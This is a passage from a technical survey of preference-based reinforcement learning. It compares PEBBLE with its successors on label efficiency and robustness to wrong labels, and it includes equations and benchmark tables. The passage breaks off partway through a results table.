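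Researchers do not always define these teachers the same way. *B-Pref*'s Equal teacher labels pairs with similar returns as ties. *PB²* (2025), which trains a population of agents to produce more varied queries, says it follows this teacher but labels such pairs at random. Over very many labels, the average effect is the same, but some of the experiments in *PB²* use only 4 to 20 queries, so few that random labels can push the learned reward in the wrong direction. The original Skip teacher discards pairs in which both segments are poor, whereas Metcalf and colleagues' version discards 10% of queries at random.

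### Choosing queries and spreading them out

For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues also tried hybrid selection rules on Quadruped. These rules first picked uncertain pairs and then kept a varied subset of them, but they did not beat uncertainty alone. In the PEBBLE paper's manipulation experiments, the selection rule made little difference on the two easier tasks, Drawer Close and Window Open, while uncertain queries generally did better on the four harder ones.

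The test of falling and rising label schedules found no big gain, but the changes it tested were fairly mild. The falling schedule doubled the size of the first session, and the rising one halved it. Both were far from collecting every label at the start, which did a lot of harm in 2017.

### Where PEBBLE's lead comes from

In the PEBBLE paper's main comparison, the two methods differed in their learning algorithm, relabelling, exploration before the first query, and rule for choosing queries. The experiments rule out some of these differences as the whole explanation for the results.

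SAC learns from less experience than PPO even when both have the ground-truth reward, so PEBBLE could outscore PrefPPO for reasons unrelated to labels. Lee and colleagues' comparison accounts for this by measuring each method against its own upper limit, the same algorithm trained on the ground-truth reward. PEBBLE reached SAC's level while PrefPPO fell short of PPO's, so learning from labels reduced PrefPPO's performance but not PEBBLE's.

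Exploration explains part of the difference. When Lee and colleagues added it to PrefPPO, the results improved on Quadruped and Walker. PEBBLE can still benefit more from exploration, because only PEBBLE keeps the exploration steps for later training. The choice of queries probably explains little of the difference on Walker and Cheetah, where PEBBLE did about equally well with every selection rule.

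*B-Pref* then used exploration and the same selection rule for both methods, and PEBBLE still led in most environments. That leaves SAC and relabelling as possible explanations. Their effects are hard to separate because PPO keeps no old experience to relabel, and SAC did considerably worse without relabelling on Quadruped. Neither paper reports training PPO on PEBBLE's finished reward model and SAC on PrefPPO's, which would be a useful experiment. If SAC did equally well with both reward models, PEBBLE's lead would come from the algorithm and not from better rewards.

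Two tests give some evidence of how good PEBBLE's learned rewards are. Lee and colleagues plotted the learned and ground-truth rewards over episodes of the trained robots and found them reasonably well aligned, apart from their scale. Metcalf and colleagues froze PEBBLE's reward models and trained new SAC agents on them. The new agents usually did slightly worse than the originals on Walker. On Quadruped they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of labels. These results are less alarming than the collapses Ibarz and colleagues saw on Atari.

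By 2025, some papers were testing new methods against PEBBLE and its successors but not against PrefPPO. The baselines in *PB²* are PEBBLE, three later methods that build on it and a simple sampling method. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the *B-Pref* implementation of PEBBLE as its baseline, with 100 labels on Walker and 1,000 on Door Open. The re-run by Metcalf and colleagues therefore remains the most detailed numerical comparison of the two methods, although its scores for PrefPPO are the hardest to interpret.

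### People, images, sparse rewards and waiting

None of these head-to-head scores involve human labels. The six teachers are simpler than people, since each has a single fault. Lee and colleagues tested the faults one at a time to isolate their effects, though they note that the faults could be combined. All six teachers judge by the benchmark's reward, so they can't penalize a one-legged walk unless that reward does.

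PEBBLE matched SAC with several times more labels than its developers gave when they labelled clips themselves, which was between 50 and 200 per behaviour. With 200 error-free labels in the re-run, PEBBLE averaged 52% of SAC's score on Walker, 54% on Quadruped and 71% on Cheetah. With 50, it averaged between 21% and 38%.

In both 2021 papers, the agents and reward models received exact measurements such as joint angles, which a robot outside a simulator may not have for the objects around it. Metcalf and colleagues also ran PEBBLE from small camera images, with error-free labels:

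| Task and number of labels | From measurements | From images |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Cheetah, 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Quadruped, 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Button Press, 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Sweep Into, 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

On Walker and Cheetah, the change from measurements to images did far more damage than any of the faulty teachers.

*B-Pref* also leaves out sparse rewards, which an agent earns only on success. Lee and colleagues excluded them, along with images, because they bring separate difficulties such as exploration. With sparse rewards, a scripted teacher also could not rank two failed attempts, as in Enduro. Dense rewards let it rank them, so the benchmarks cannot measure how much a human teacher would add.

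The learning curves measure training in agent steps rather than hours, so they leave out the time PEBBLE pauses for labelling. With its largest budget, 50,000 labels in sessions of 128, training would stop about 390 times to wait for a person.

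## 2022–2026: choosing and reusing labels after PEBBLE

With 200 labels or fewer, PEBBLE falls well short of an agent trained on the real reward. Researchers have since tried to get more from each label, usually by changing one part of PEBBLE and keeping the rest the same. Nearly all their tests used an error-free scripted teacher, so the results measure only the value of correct labels.

### SURF: guessed labels and cropped clips

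A run with 100 labels still stores hundreds of thousands of steps that nobody has compared. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses this experience by letting the reward model label some pairs itself. The program draws unlabelled pairs of segments from the replay buffer and predicts which segment the teacher would prefer. If the probability of that answer is above 0.99 (0.999 on some tasks), the program trains on it as if the teacher had given it. At these thresholds, the predicted rewards of the two segments must differ by at least 4.6 and 6.9 respectively.

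Training the model on its own guesses looks circular, and it changes very little by itself, because a pair already predicted with 99% confidence has a slope of only 0.01. The other half of SURF, temporal cropping, makes the guesses more useful. It cuts a shorter stretch from each clip in the pair, with equal lengths but different starting points, and keeps the label. SURF guesses the label from the full clips but trains on the cropped ones, so the model has to learn to predict the same label from less of each clip.

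The program also crops the clips that the teacher labelled. With 60-step clips and crops of 45 to 55 steps, one label yields 1,441 different training pairs, although they overlap heavily. Cropping assumes that the teacher would give the same answer for the cropped clips, which is false if the crop removes the decisive moment. Guesses that are confident but wrong also pass the threshold.

SURF with 400 labels matched SAC on the Window Open task, while PEBBLE with 400 was far behind. PEBBLE had needed 2,500 labels in its own paper. On Walker with 100 labels, guessed labels and cropping each helped, and using both helped most.

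### RUNE: exploring where the reward is uncertain

PEBBLE explores before the first query and then follows the learned reward. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, continued the exploration with a bonus called RUNE. At each step the agent receives

$$r_t = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}, \qquad \beta_t = 0.05\,(1-\rho)^t,$$

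where the mean and standard deviation are over the ensemble's three reward networks. The 2017 method used ensemble disagreement to choose among clips it already had. RUNE uses it to produce new behaviour that would be worth labelling. Unlike PEBBLE's exploration reward, it gives no bonus for a new way of lying in a heap if all three networks agree on its reward.

The bonus is small because the networks' outputs stay between −1 and 1. It also fades, halving about every 6,900 steps when $\rho = 0.0001$.

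On Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, PEBBLE had a success rate of 80%, and PEBBLE with RUNE had 100%. Each figure is an average of five runs. PEBBLE's standard deviation was 40 points, which is what four runs at 100% and one at 0% would give, so the whole difference could come from one unlucky run.

### MRN: tuning the reward through the critic

In PEBBLE, labels reach the critic only through the reward model. Liu, Bai and colleagues, in *Meta-Reward-Net* (2022), added a check on whether the critic itself agrees with the labels. Their method, MRN, repeats four steps at intervals of 1,000 to 10,000 training steps:

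1. A copy of the critic takes one learning step using the current rewards.
2. The program predicts each label from the copy's value $Q(s_0,a_0)$ for the first step of each clip, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. It adjusts the reward model in the direction that would have improved those predictions.
4. The real critic and the policy learn from the adjusted rewards.

The reward model also continues to train on the labels in the ordinary way.

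The second step has a weakness, because $Q(s_0,a_0)$ estimates what the current policy would earn from that point on, which may differ from what happened in the clip. Suppose an old clip begins in a good stance and ends in a fall that the current policy would avoid. The teacher correctly ranks the clip low and the critic correctly assigns its first step a high value, but MRN treats the difference as an error. Metcalf and colleagues raise the related concern that the policy could bias the reward function used to train it.

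On Quadruped with 50 labels, MRN reached 83% of SAC's score in their tests and PEBBLE 38%.

### The three methods on the same tasks

That result comes from a comparison in which Metcalf and colleagues ran PEBBLE and all three extensions ten times per condition. The scores are relative to SAC and averaged over training:

| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
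| Walker, 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Walker, 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Quadruped, 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Quadruped, 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah, 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Cheetah, 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Button Press, 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Sweep Into, 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
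| Sweep Into, 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

RUNE loses its advantage on Sweep Into here, and its mean is no better than PEBBLE's. MRN has the highest mean of the four, but 87% of its lead over PEBBLE comes from Quadruped. SURF's gains are spread more widely and are large with 50 labels, though it does much worse than PEBBLE on Cheetah with 500 labels.

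Metcalf and colleagues got a higher mean, 0.64, with their own method, REED, which uses unlabelled experience without guessing labels for it. Part of the reward model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, and it can train on every stored step. A final layer then learns the preferences. The 0.64 is for the better of REED's two versions. The other failed completely on both manipulation tasks.

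### Query–policy misalignment

SURF, RUNE and MRN all kept the 2017 rule of querying pairs on which the reward networks disagree. In 2023, Hu and colleagues found that such queries often show behaviour the current policy no longer produces, a problem they named query–policy misalignment.

For example, a robot that has learned to stand no longer rolls on the floor, so a label comparing two ways of rolling does not help it improve the steps it is now trying.

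In Hu and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE chose its queries from the latest 100 episodes. If it picked the two segments in a query at random, both would come from the latest ten episodes only 1% of the time. Hu and colleagues also computed how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried segments, and found the likelihood low for PEBBLE's queries.

They support the argument with a bound on the critic's error. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward over the states and actions that the current policy $\pi$ visits, and $\alpha$ the average error the critic makes there in estimating returns under the learned reward. Then

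$$\text{average value error under } \pi \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can make the value estimates wrong by 1. The bound doesn't include reward errors in states the policy never visits, but it covers only the current policy's value. To improve, the agent must also compare its usual actions with ones it rarely takes.

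Their remedy, query–policy alignment (QPA), makes three changes:

- It picks query pairs at random from the latest ten episodes, or the latest 30 or 60 on manipulation tasks. These are only nearly on-policy, since the policy has changed a little since then, but they require no extra experience.
- Half of each batch that SAC learns from comes from the same recent episodes, so the critic trains most where the labels are.
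- The program makes 20 cropped pairs from each label, in the manner of SURF.

QPA changes the queries only by shrinking one buffer in PEBBLE's code. It also needs only one reward network, because it doesn't measure disagreement between networks.

Hu and colleagues first tried recent queries on their small navigation task, with eight labels in total on five-step segments. PEBBLE learned faster with them than with random or disagreement-based queries. They then compared the full method with PEBBLE and SURF at equal budgets. Locomotion scores are final returns and Meta-World scores are success rates:

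| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC with real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (walk), 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker (run), 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah (run), 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped (walk), 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid (stand), 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Door Unlock, 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Drawer Open, 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
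| Door Open, 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

On Walker, QPA scored higher with 60 labels (672) than PEBBLE did with 150 (571). The manipulation results are much weaker evidence, because the leads are only five to seven points over five runs and PEBBLE's standard deviation is around 40 points.

The table can't show which change was responsible, but Hu and colleagues also tested the choice of queries separately. Changing only PEBBLE's queries improved its performance considerably on Walker and Cheetah, while taking 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the whole replay buffer made QPA worse. Together, these results are strong evidence that the age of the behaviour matters, at least on locomotion tasks with few labels.

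### Can the reward train another agent?

If labels are collected mostly on one agent's behaviour, the reward model may be unreliable on other behaviour, which would matter to anyone who wanted to reuse it. McKinney and colleagues tested reward models for Half-Cheetah and found that they were worst at training new agents when the labelled clips showed mostly good running and little of the clumsy movement that a new agent must go through as it learns.

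McKinney and colleagues also built a small grid world with two rooms that rewards the agent for staying in the inner one. The original agent stayed there, so few labels covered the outer room, and a single reward network accidentally gave some outer squares very high rewards. Some new agents trained on the frozen reward did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero. An ensemble of five networks averaged out the accidental rewards, and all the new agents then did at least as well as the originals. The originals scored about the same with one network or five, so the problem would not have shown up in an ordinary benchmark score.

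This is a reason for caution about QPA, which uses one reward network and concentrates its queries on recent behaviour. But QPA's queries follow the agent from its first clumsy attempts, so its labels may cover that stage well. The scores in the table come from agents that trained alongside their reward models, so they don't show whether the caution is warranted.

McKinney and colleagues accept that someone who needs only a passable policy for the same environment can keep the agent and discard the reward. Reusing a learned reward does not always fail, either. In tests by Metcalf and colleagues, new agents trained on PEBBLE's frozen reward models often did nearly as well as the originals. PEBBLE's ensemble of three networks may have helped. Half-Cheetah's real reward is nearly linear, and McKinney and colleagues warn that failures on harder tasks may have other causes.

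### STAR: limiting overconfidence

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) addressed the problem that a reward model trained on few labels becomes overconfident in them. It applied label smoothing to the reward model, which *B-Pref* (Lee and colleagues) had tried against wrong labels, with marginal gains. *STAR* instead used smoothing to reduce overfitting to correct labels, and tasks with fewer labels benefited from stronger smoothing.

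STAR also constrains the policy, because an actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overestimates. It trains a second, more conservative critic using only actions in the replay buffer, and penalises the policy for moving far from the actions this critic rates highly. On Cheetah, the value estimates were 7% too high with STAR, 25% with MRN and 32% with SURF.

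Averaged over six tasks with between 100 and 4,000 labels, scores relative to SAC were 0.94 for STAR, 0.70 for MRN, 0.53 for PEBBLE and 0.43 for SURF. Smoothing and the restraint on the policy both contributed to STAR's performance. On Sweep Into, STAR succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 60% without smoothing, 51% without the restraint and 42% without either.

STAR averaged 1.00 on the three Meta-World tasks, which should mean that it equalled SAC. But it succeeded only 65% of the time on Window Open in the ablation, so SAC may have done poorly there too. STAR also replaces SAC with TD3, another off-policy algorithm, and this change could account for part of its lead over PEBBLE.

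### PAWS: judging whole segments

All the methods above train the agent on rewards for single steps, although the labels concern whole segments. Many different step rewards add up to the same totals, so the labels can't say which is right. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid relying on single steps. They fit an advantage function, which scores how good an action is compared with the alternatives, and add up its values over each segment $\tau$ to get $A(\tau)$. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with each segment weighted by

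$$w(\tau) = \exp\!\big(A(\tau)/\lambda\big).$$

A small $\lambda$ makes the policy copy only the few best segments, and a large one makes it copy all segments about equally. The program chooses $\lambda$ to reach a target effective number of segments, defined as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. This number is 10 for ten equal weights and close to 1 if one weight dominates. On Meta-World, the target was 10% of the data.

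With 500 labels, PAWS averaged 78% success on ten Meta-World tasks, compared with 74% for the best competing method and 57% for plain imitation. With 50 labels, it led the best competing method by less than two percentage points. Using the same kind of advantage function one step at a time lowered success from 78% to between 63% and 67%, which is the clearest evidence for the idea.

The data suited the method because each segment came from one of four policies of different quality, so segments seldom mixed good and bad actions. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights work less well when segments do mix them. They also tested labels from ten people, who each compared 50 pairs per task. PAWS reached up to 86% on Door Open, against 77% for the best competing method, but led by only two points on Button Press.

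These scores are not comparable with PEBBLE's, because PAWS learned offline from a fixed set of recordings that included good behaviour, whereas PEBBLE has to discover good behaviour itself. The PAWS experiments did not include PEBBLE as a baseline.

### Where PEBBLE stands

PEBBLE is now mainly a baseline and a foundation for other methods. Several successors clearly beat it when labels are few but clean. Among those that learn by interacting with the environment, QPA and STAR have the best evidence. These results don't show which of the two is better, because Bai and colleagues left QPA out of their comparison.

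Small differences between the successors are weak evidence that one method is better, because different tasks, budgets and settings were enough to reverse the order of SURF and PEBBLE. SURF had a higher average than PEBBLE in the tests by Metcalf and colleagues, but a lower one in those by Bai and colleagues, and it did worse than PEBBLE on most of the tasks that Hu and colleagues ran.

PEBBLE's disadvantage also shrinks with more labels. When Liu and colleagues compared it with SURF and MRN on Walker and Door Open, the three methods' results drew closer as the number of labels rose from 100 to 2,000.

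## 2021–2026: random label errors and ways to limit their damage

Most of PEBBLE's successors do worse than PEBBLE when some labels are wrong. In *RIME*'s comparison on Walker, averaged over five error rates of up to 30%, PEBBLE scored 692, RUNE 584, MRN 537 and SURF 211. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* offers a plausible reason for SURF's low score: the labels that SURF's reward model predicts can amplify mistakes the model has already learned.

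The *RIME* comparison flips labels at random at a fixed rate, as B-Pref's Mistake teacher does. People don't make mistakes this evenly, but random flips are the easiest errors to analyse, and most defences target them.

### How flips weaken the signal

Suppose a teacher would prefer segment A with probability $p$, and a program flips each answer with probability $e$. The share of labels that favour A is then

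$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

If each label is flipped with a probability $e$ below one half, the better segment still wins more often than it loses, so the ranking doesn't change. But its margin above 50% is multiplied by $1-2e$, which leaves 80% of the margin when $e$ is 0.1 and 20% when $e$ is 0.4.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. If we ask about a nearly even pair $n$ times, chance moves the observed share by about $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so the $n$ needed to detect the lead grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate. For clearer pairs, errors multiply the number of labels needed by a larger factor, because a few correct labels would have been enough.

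| Error rate | A true preference of 0.9 looks like | Labels needed for a nearly even pair | Labels needed for a 0.9 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 1× | 1× |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 20% | 0.74 | 2.8× | 5.9× |
| 30% | 0.66 | 6.3× | 16× |
| 40% | 0.58 | 25× | 68× |

If we know the error rate, we can correct the loss for it. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) does this for comparisons between policies that affect several people. Write $\ell(y)$ for the loss on the answer the teacher gave and $\ell(-y)$ for the loss on the opposite answer. The corrected loss is

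$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(y) - e\,\ell(-y)}{1-2e}.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the correct answer. However, at an error rate of 40% it is three times the loss on the given answer minus twice the loss on the opposite one, so a single label can change it a lot. The correction removes the bias that flips cause but doesn't recover the information lost to them, so the number of comparisons needed still grows with $1/(1-2e)^2$.

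### When theory says the errors average out

The most detailed theory of learning from noisy preferences concerns language models. Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study methods that train a language model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are far enough apart, the trained model makes almost no errors on new pairs as long as

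$$e \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+c}{c}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of labels and $c$ is larger for tighter clusters. With enough labels the tolerable error rate approaches one half. For loose clusters, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as $1/(c^2(1-2e)^2)$, which contains the same factor as the simple calculation. Close to an error rate of one half, the model's own error rises roughly in a straight line towards 50%.

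Im and Li then flipped labels in two real datasets and trained Llama models on them. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average representations of the two answers were 18.3 units apart for one dataset and 5.1 for the other. Accuracy held at higher label error rates on the first dataset than on the second.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a similar result for reward learning with very large amounts of data. Of its 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless answer, yet performance followed the same scaling trend as without noise, with a slightly looser fit. The theory predicts this trend under noise only with more comparisons than the noiseless case requires.

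These results depend on conditions that PEBBLE doesn't meet. Im and Li's guarantee covers a fixed dataset and training that stops after a limited number of steps, and they leave open what happens when feedback arrives during reinforcement learning. PEBBLE often has only a few hundred labels, and the agent's behaviour determines which clips get labelled next.

### Why PEBBLE loses more than the arithmetic predicts

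*RIME*'s appendix allows a rough test of the arithmetic, because it varies PEBBLE's error rate and number of labels separately. For nearly even pairs, 10,000 labels with 10% errors should be worth about 6,400 correct ones, and 20,000 labels with 20% errors about 7,200. PEBBLE should therefore do at least as well in the second case. On Button Press, it succeeded 93% of the time in the first case and 26% in the second. Its scores also fell on Walker (from 749 to 656) and Quadruped (from 292 to 212), where the number of labels also doubled. These are averages of five runs that varied widely, but PEBBLE did worse in the second case on all three tasks, and the gap on Button Press is very large.

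The arithmetic assumes that errors cancel out, which requires a model that can't fit each label separately. PEBBLE's reward networks are large enough to almost fit each label separately, and the teacher usually sees a pair only once, so no second answer directly contradicts a wrong label. *RIME* cites research showing that neural networks learn patterns that hold for many examples before they memorise individual errors, and filters for wrong labels rely on this order.

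In reinforcement learning, a memorised error also affects later data. If a few wrong labels make sliding look better than stepping, the robot slides more often, so later queries contain more sliding and less stepping. *RIME* identifies another problem that arises when exploration ends. PEBBLE keeps the policy it learned while exploring but resets the critic, which then learns from a reward model trained on a few faulty labels. The new critic can make the policy unlearn what it gained from exploration.

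### RIME: keep, drop or reverse

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE. For each label, it measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the reward model's prediction. When the teacher picks one segment, this divergence is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of the teacher's choice. It is near zero when $q$ is close to 1 and grows as $q$ falls.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1-e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong answer. The divergence of a wrong label must therefore be at least

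$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.2, every wrong label has a divergence of at least 1.7, so wrong labels are easy to separate from right ones. But the two ranges of divergence start to overlap when $\rho$ reaches 0.69, the loss when the model gives both options equal probability. The argument therefore separates right from wrong labels only if the reward model already ranks every correctly labelled pair correctly, which is a demanding condition for a model that is still learning.

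At each update of the reward model, RIME applies the filter in these steps:

1. It sets $\rho$ to the largest divergence among the labels it used in the previous update.
2. It adds a margin to the lower threshold, equal to the standard deviation of the divergences times a factor that falls from 3 to 1 during training. The margin allows for correct labels on new behaviour, which the model predicts badly at first.
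3. It trains on labels below the lower threshold as they are.
4. It reverses labels with a divergence above $3\ln 10 = 6.9$, to which the model gave a probability below one in a thousand, and trains on the reversed labels.
5. It leaves out the labels in between, although a later update can bring them back.

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Early in training the lower threshold is 3.2, so RIME keeps any label with a predicted probability above 4%. Later the threshold falls to 2.2, and RIME keeps only labels with a predicted probability above 11%.

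This kind of filter needs a reasonable reward model from the start. RIME therefore trains the reward model during exploration to predict the exploration reward, which its developers call a warm start, and keeps the policy, critic and reward model when labelling begins. The exploration reward contains no information about the task, but it gives the critic a consistent signal across the transition.

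### How much RIME helps

The main experiments in *RIME* increase the number of labels along with the error rate, for example from 500 to 1,000 on Walker once errors reach 20%. The cost of errors is clearer in additional runs with a fixed budget:

| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE: 10% errors | PEBBLE: 20% | PEBBLE: 30% | RIME: 10% errors | RIME: 20% | RIME: 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | 749 | 490 | 230 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
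| Quadruped, 2,000 | 292 | 171 | 125 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | 93% | 22% | 18% | 100% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | 37% | 20% | 16% | 47% | 41% | 2% |

RIME is most useful at an error rate of 20%. At 30%, it has no advantage on Quadruped or Hammer with these numbers of labels. Doubling those numbers at the 30% error rate raised its score to 741 on Walker, 301 on Quadruped and 80% on Button Press.

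At higher error rates, extra labels help little. On Walker with 40% errors, RIME scored 498 with 1,000 labels and 555 with 10,000. By the arithmetic for nearly even pairs, those 10,000 labels are worth 400 correct ones. The score of 741 came from 1,000 labels with 30% errors, which are worth only 160. The filter evidently doesn't recover all the information that remains in very noisy labels.

On Walker, the warm start and the filter together improved the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. With 1,000 labels and a 30% error rate, PEBBLE scored 431. It scored 483 with only the warm start added, 457 with only the filter, and 741 with both. On Button Press, the filter accounted for most of the improvement, raising success from 22% to 65% by itself.

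Adaptive denoising training, a much simpler filter, drops the labels with the largest losses, up to a fixed share. At 30% errors it reached 74% on Button Press and 295 on Quadruped, close to RIME's 80% and 301, but it was well behind on Walker and Hammer. Its maximum share was also 30%, which a user wouldn't normally know to choose. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the absolute difference between label and prediction raised PEBBLE's success on Button Press from 22% to 71%. Like the random-answer term that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, this loss gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions. The baselines did not include the 2017 term, although it is easy to add.

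Five students with no background in robotics also taught the Hopper to do backflips, and RIME clearly beat PEBBLE with 100 labels from each student. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a hand-written reward for backflips. If those had been random errors, 100 labels would have been about as useful as four correct ones, hardly enough to teach a backflip. Many of the contradictions were therefore probably close calls or reasonable disagreements with the hand-written reward.

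RIME scored lower on Walker in an independent re-run. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* reports scores of 848, 633, 363 and 120 for it at error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The original paper, *RIME*, reports 894, 741 and 498 at 20%, 30% and 40%, apparently with the same 1,000 labels.

### TREND: three models that choose for one another

A reward model that filters its own labels tends to keep those that agree with its mistakes. To reduce this problem, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward models that filter labels for one another. In every batch, the second model trains on the 60% of labels on which the first model's loss is smallest. In the same way, the second model filters labels for the third, and the third for the first. The models start from different random weights and see the labels in different orders, so they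 should make somewhat different mistakes.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The policy first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. The demonstrations then supply half of the policy's training data, and a quarter after 50,000 steps. The policy therefore always has some guidance that wrong labels can't affect.

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three Meta-World tasks with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped. They gave PEBBLE and RIME the same demonstrations as TREND, but did not state how many labels the methods received in total. With 40% of labels flipped, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task. It beat the baselines that had demonstrations by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer.

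Demonstrations account for much of TREND's performance. On Button Press with 40% label errors, PEBBLE failed completely. Three reward models without a demonstration reached about 40% success, and adding one demonstration raised this to about 90%. PEBBLE with a demonstration had some success but remained well below TREND. On Hammer, reward models that selected labels for themselves did better than PEBBLE but worse than models that selected labels for one another.

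Huang and colleagues also found that, on Hammer with 40% of labels wrong, about 80% of the selected labels were correct. Of every 100 labels, TREND therefore kept about 48 correct and 12 wrong ones, and left out 12 correct and 28 wrong ones. By the arithmetic for nearly even pairs, the 60 selected labels are worth about 22 correct ones, compared with four for the original 100. This comparison overstates the gain, because the selection favours labels that the models could already predict.

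Selecting a fixed 60% of the labels suits an error rate of 40%. When only 20% are wrong, even a perfect selection would leave out a quarter of the correct ones.

### Hypothesis space batch cutting: allow a few contradictions

In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with all the reward functions that a network can represent and use each batch of labels to rule some of them out, without trying to identify which labels are wrong. If a batch has 10 labels and the user assumes that at most 20% are wrong, a reward function must agree with at least eight of them to be kept.

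The teacher's true reward function agrees with every correct label, so the method never eliminates it as long as no batch contains more wrong labels than the user allowed for. If the method required all ten votes, a single wrong label would permanently eliminate the true function.

Random flips easily break this condition. At an error rate of 20%, a batch of ten has a 32% chance of containing more than two wrong labels, so this is practically certain to happen at least once in 120 batches. The experimental conditions suited the guarantee, because the program flipped a random selection of labels within each batch and the user's assumed error rate matched the actual one. In one test on Walker, assuming a rate of 30% when the true rate was 20% did little harm, but assuming no errors hurt performance considerably.

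A program can't list every possible reward function, so the method looks for 16 networks that satisfy the voting rule. It also uses no reinforcement learning. A planner simulates many possible sequences of actions and chooses among them by their predicted reward. The baseline fits its reward model in PEBBLE's manner but uses the same planner, so these scores can't be compared with those of PEBBLE itself:

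| Task | Method | No errors | 10% errors | 20% | 30% | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | PEBBLE-style fitting | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 | 149 |
| Cartpole | Batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 | 149 |
| Walker | PEBBLE-style fitting | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 | 473 |
| Walker | Batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 | 473 |
| Humanoid | PEBBLE-style fitting | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 | 210 |
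| Humanoid | Batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 | 210 |

The budgets were 500 to 1,000 labels when there were no errors and 800 to 1,500 when 20% of the labels were wrong. At 20% errors, batch cutting also did better on three harder tasks, in which a robot hand turned a cube or a toy bunny and a four-legged robot stood up on its back legs. The advantage at high error rates is convincing within this setup, although each score averages only five runs. Xie and colleagues think reinforcement learning could replace the planner, but they did not test this.

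### Similarity as Reward Alignment: forget the pairs

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA; Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) drops the Bradley–Terry model. It puts all the winning clips in one set and all the losing clips in another, ignoring which clip was compared with which. Each pass through the data splits both sets randomly in half and trains a network to summarise each half, so that the summaries of the two winning halves are similar to each other and different from those of the losing halves. The agent's reward is the similarity between its behaviour so far and the summary of all the winning clips.

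A flipped label puts the worse clip in the winning set and the better one in the losing set. If 20% of the labels are wrong, 80% of the clips in the winning set still belong there, and the random splits train the network to find what most of them have in common. However, sorting clips into two sets loses detail, because a good clip that loses to an excellent one goes into the same set as a complete failure.

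Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA offline, on fixed recordings of simulated robots with 100 to 500 labelled pairs per task. They flipped up to 40% of the original labels. They did not test PEBBLE, which needs to ask new questions during training. Their baselines were Preference Transformer, which fits a Bradley–Terry reward model, the same method with adaptive denoising training, and DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model. Averaged over the six tasks in their main comparison, the normalised scores were:

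| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | With denoising | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 75 | 70 | 78 |
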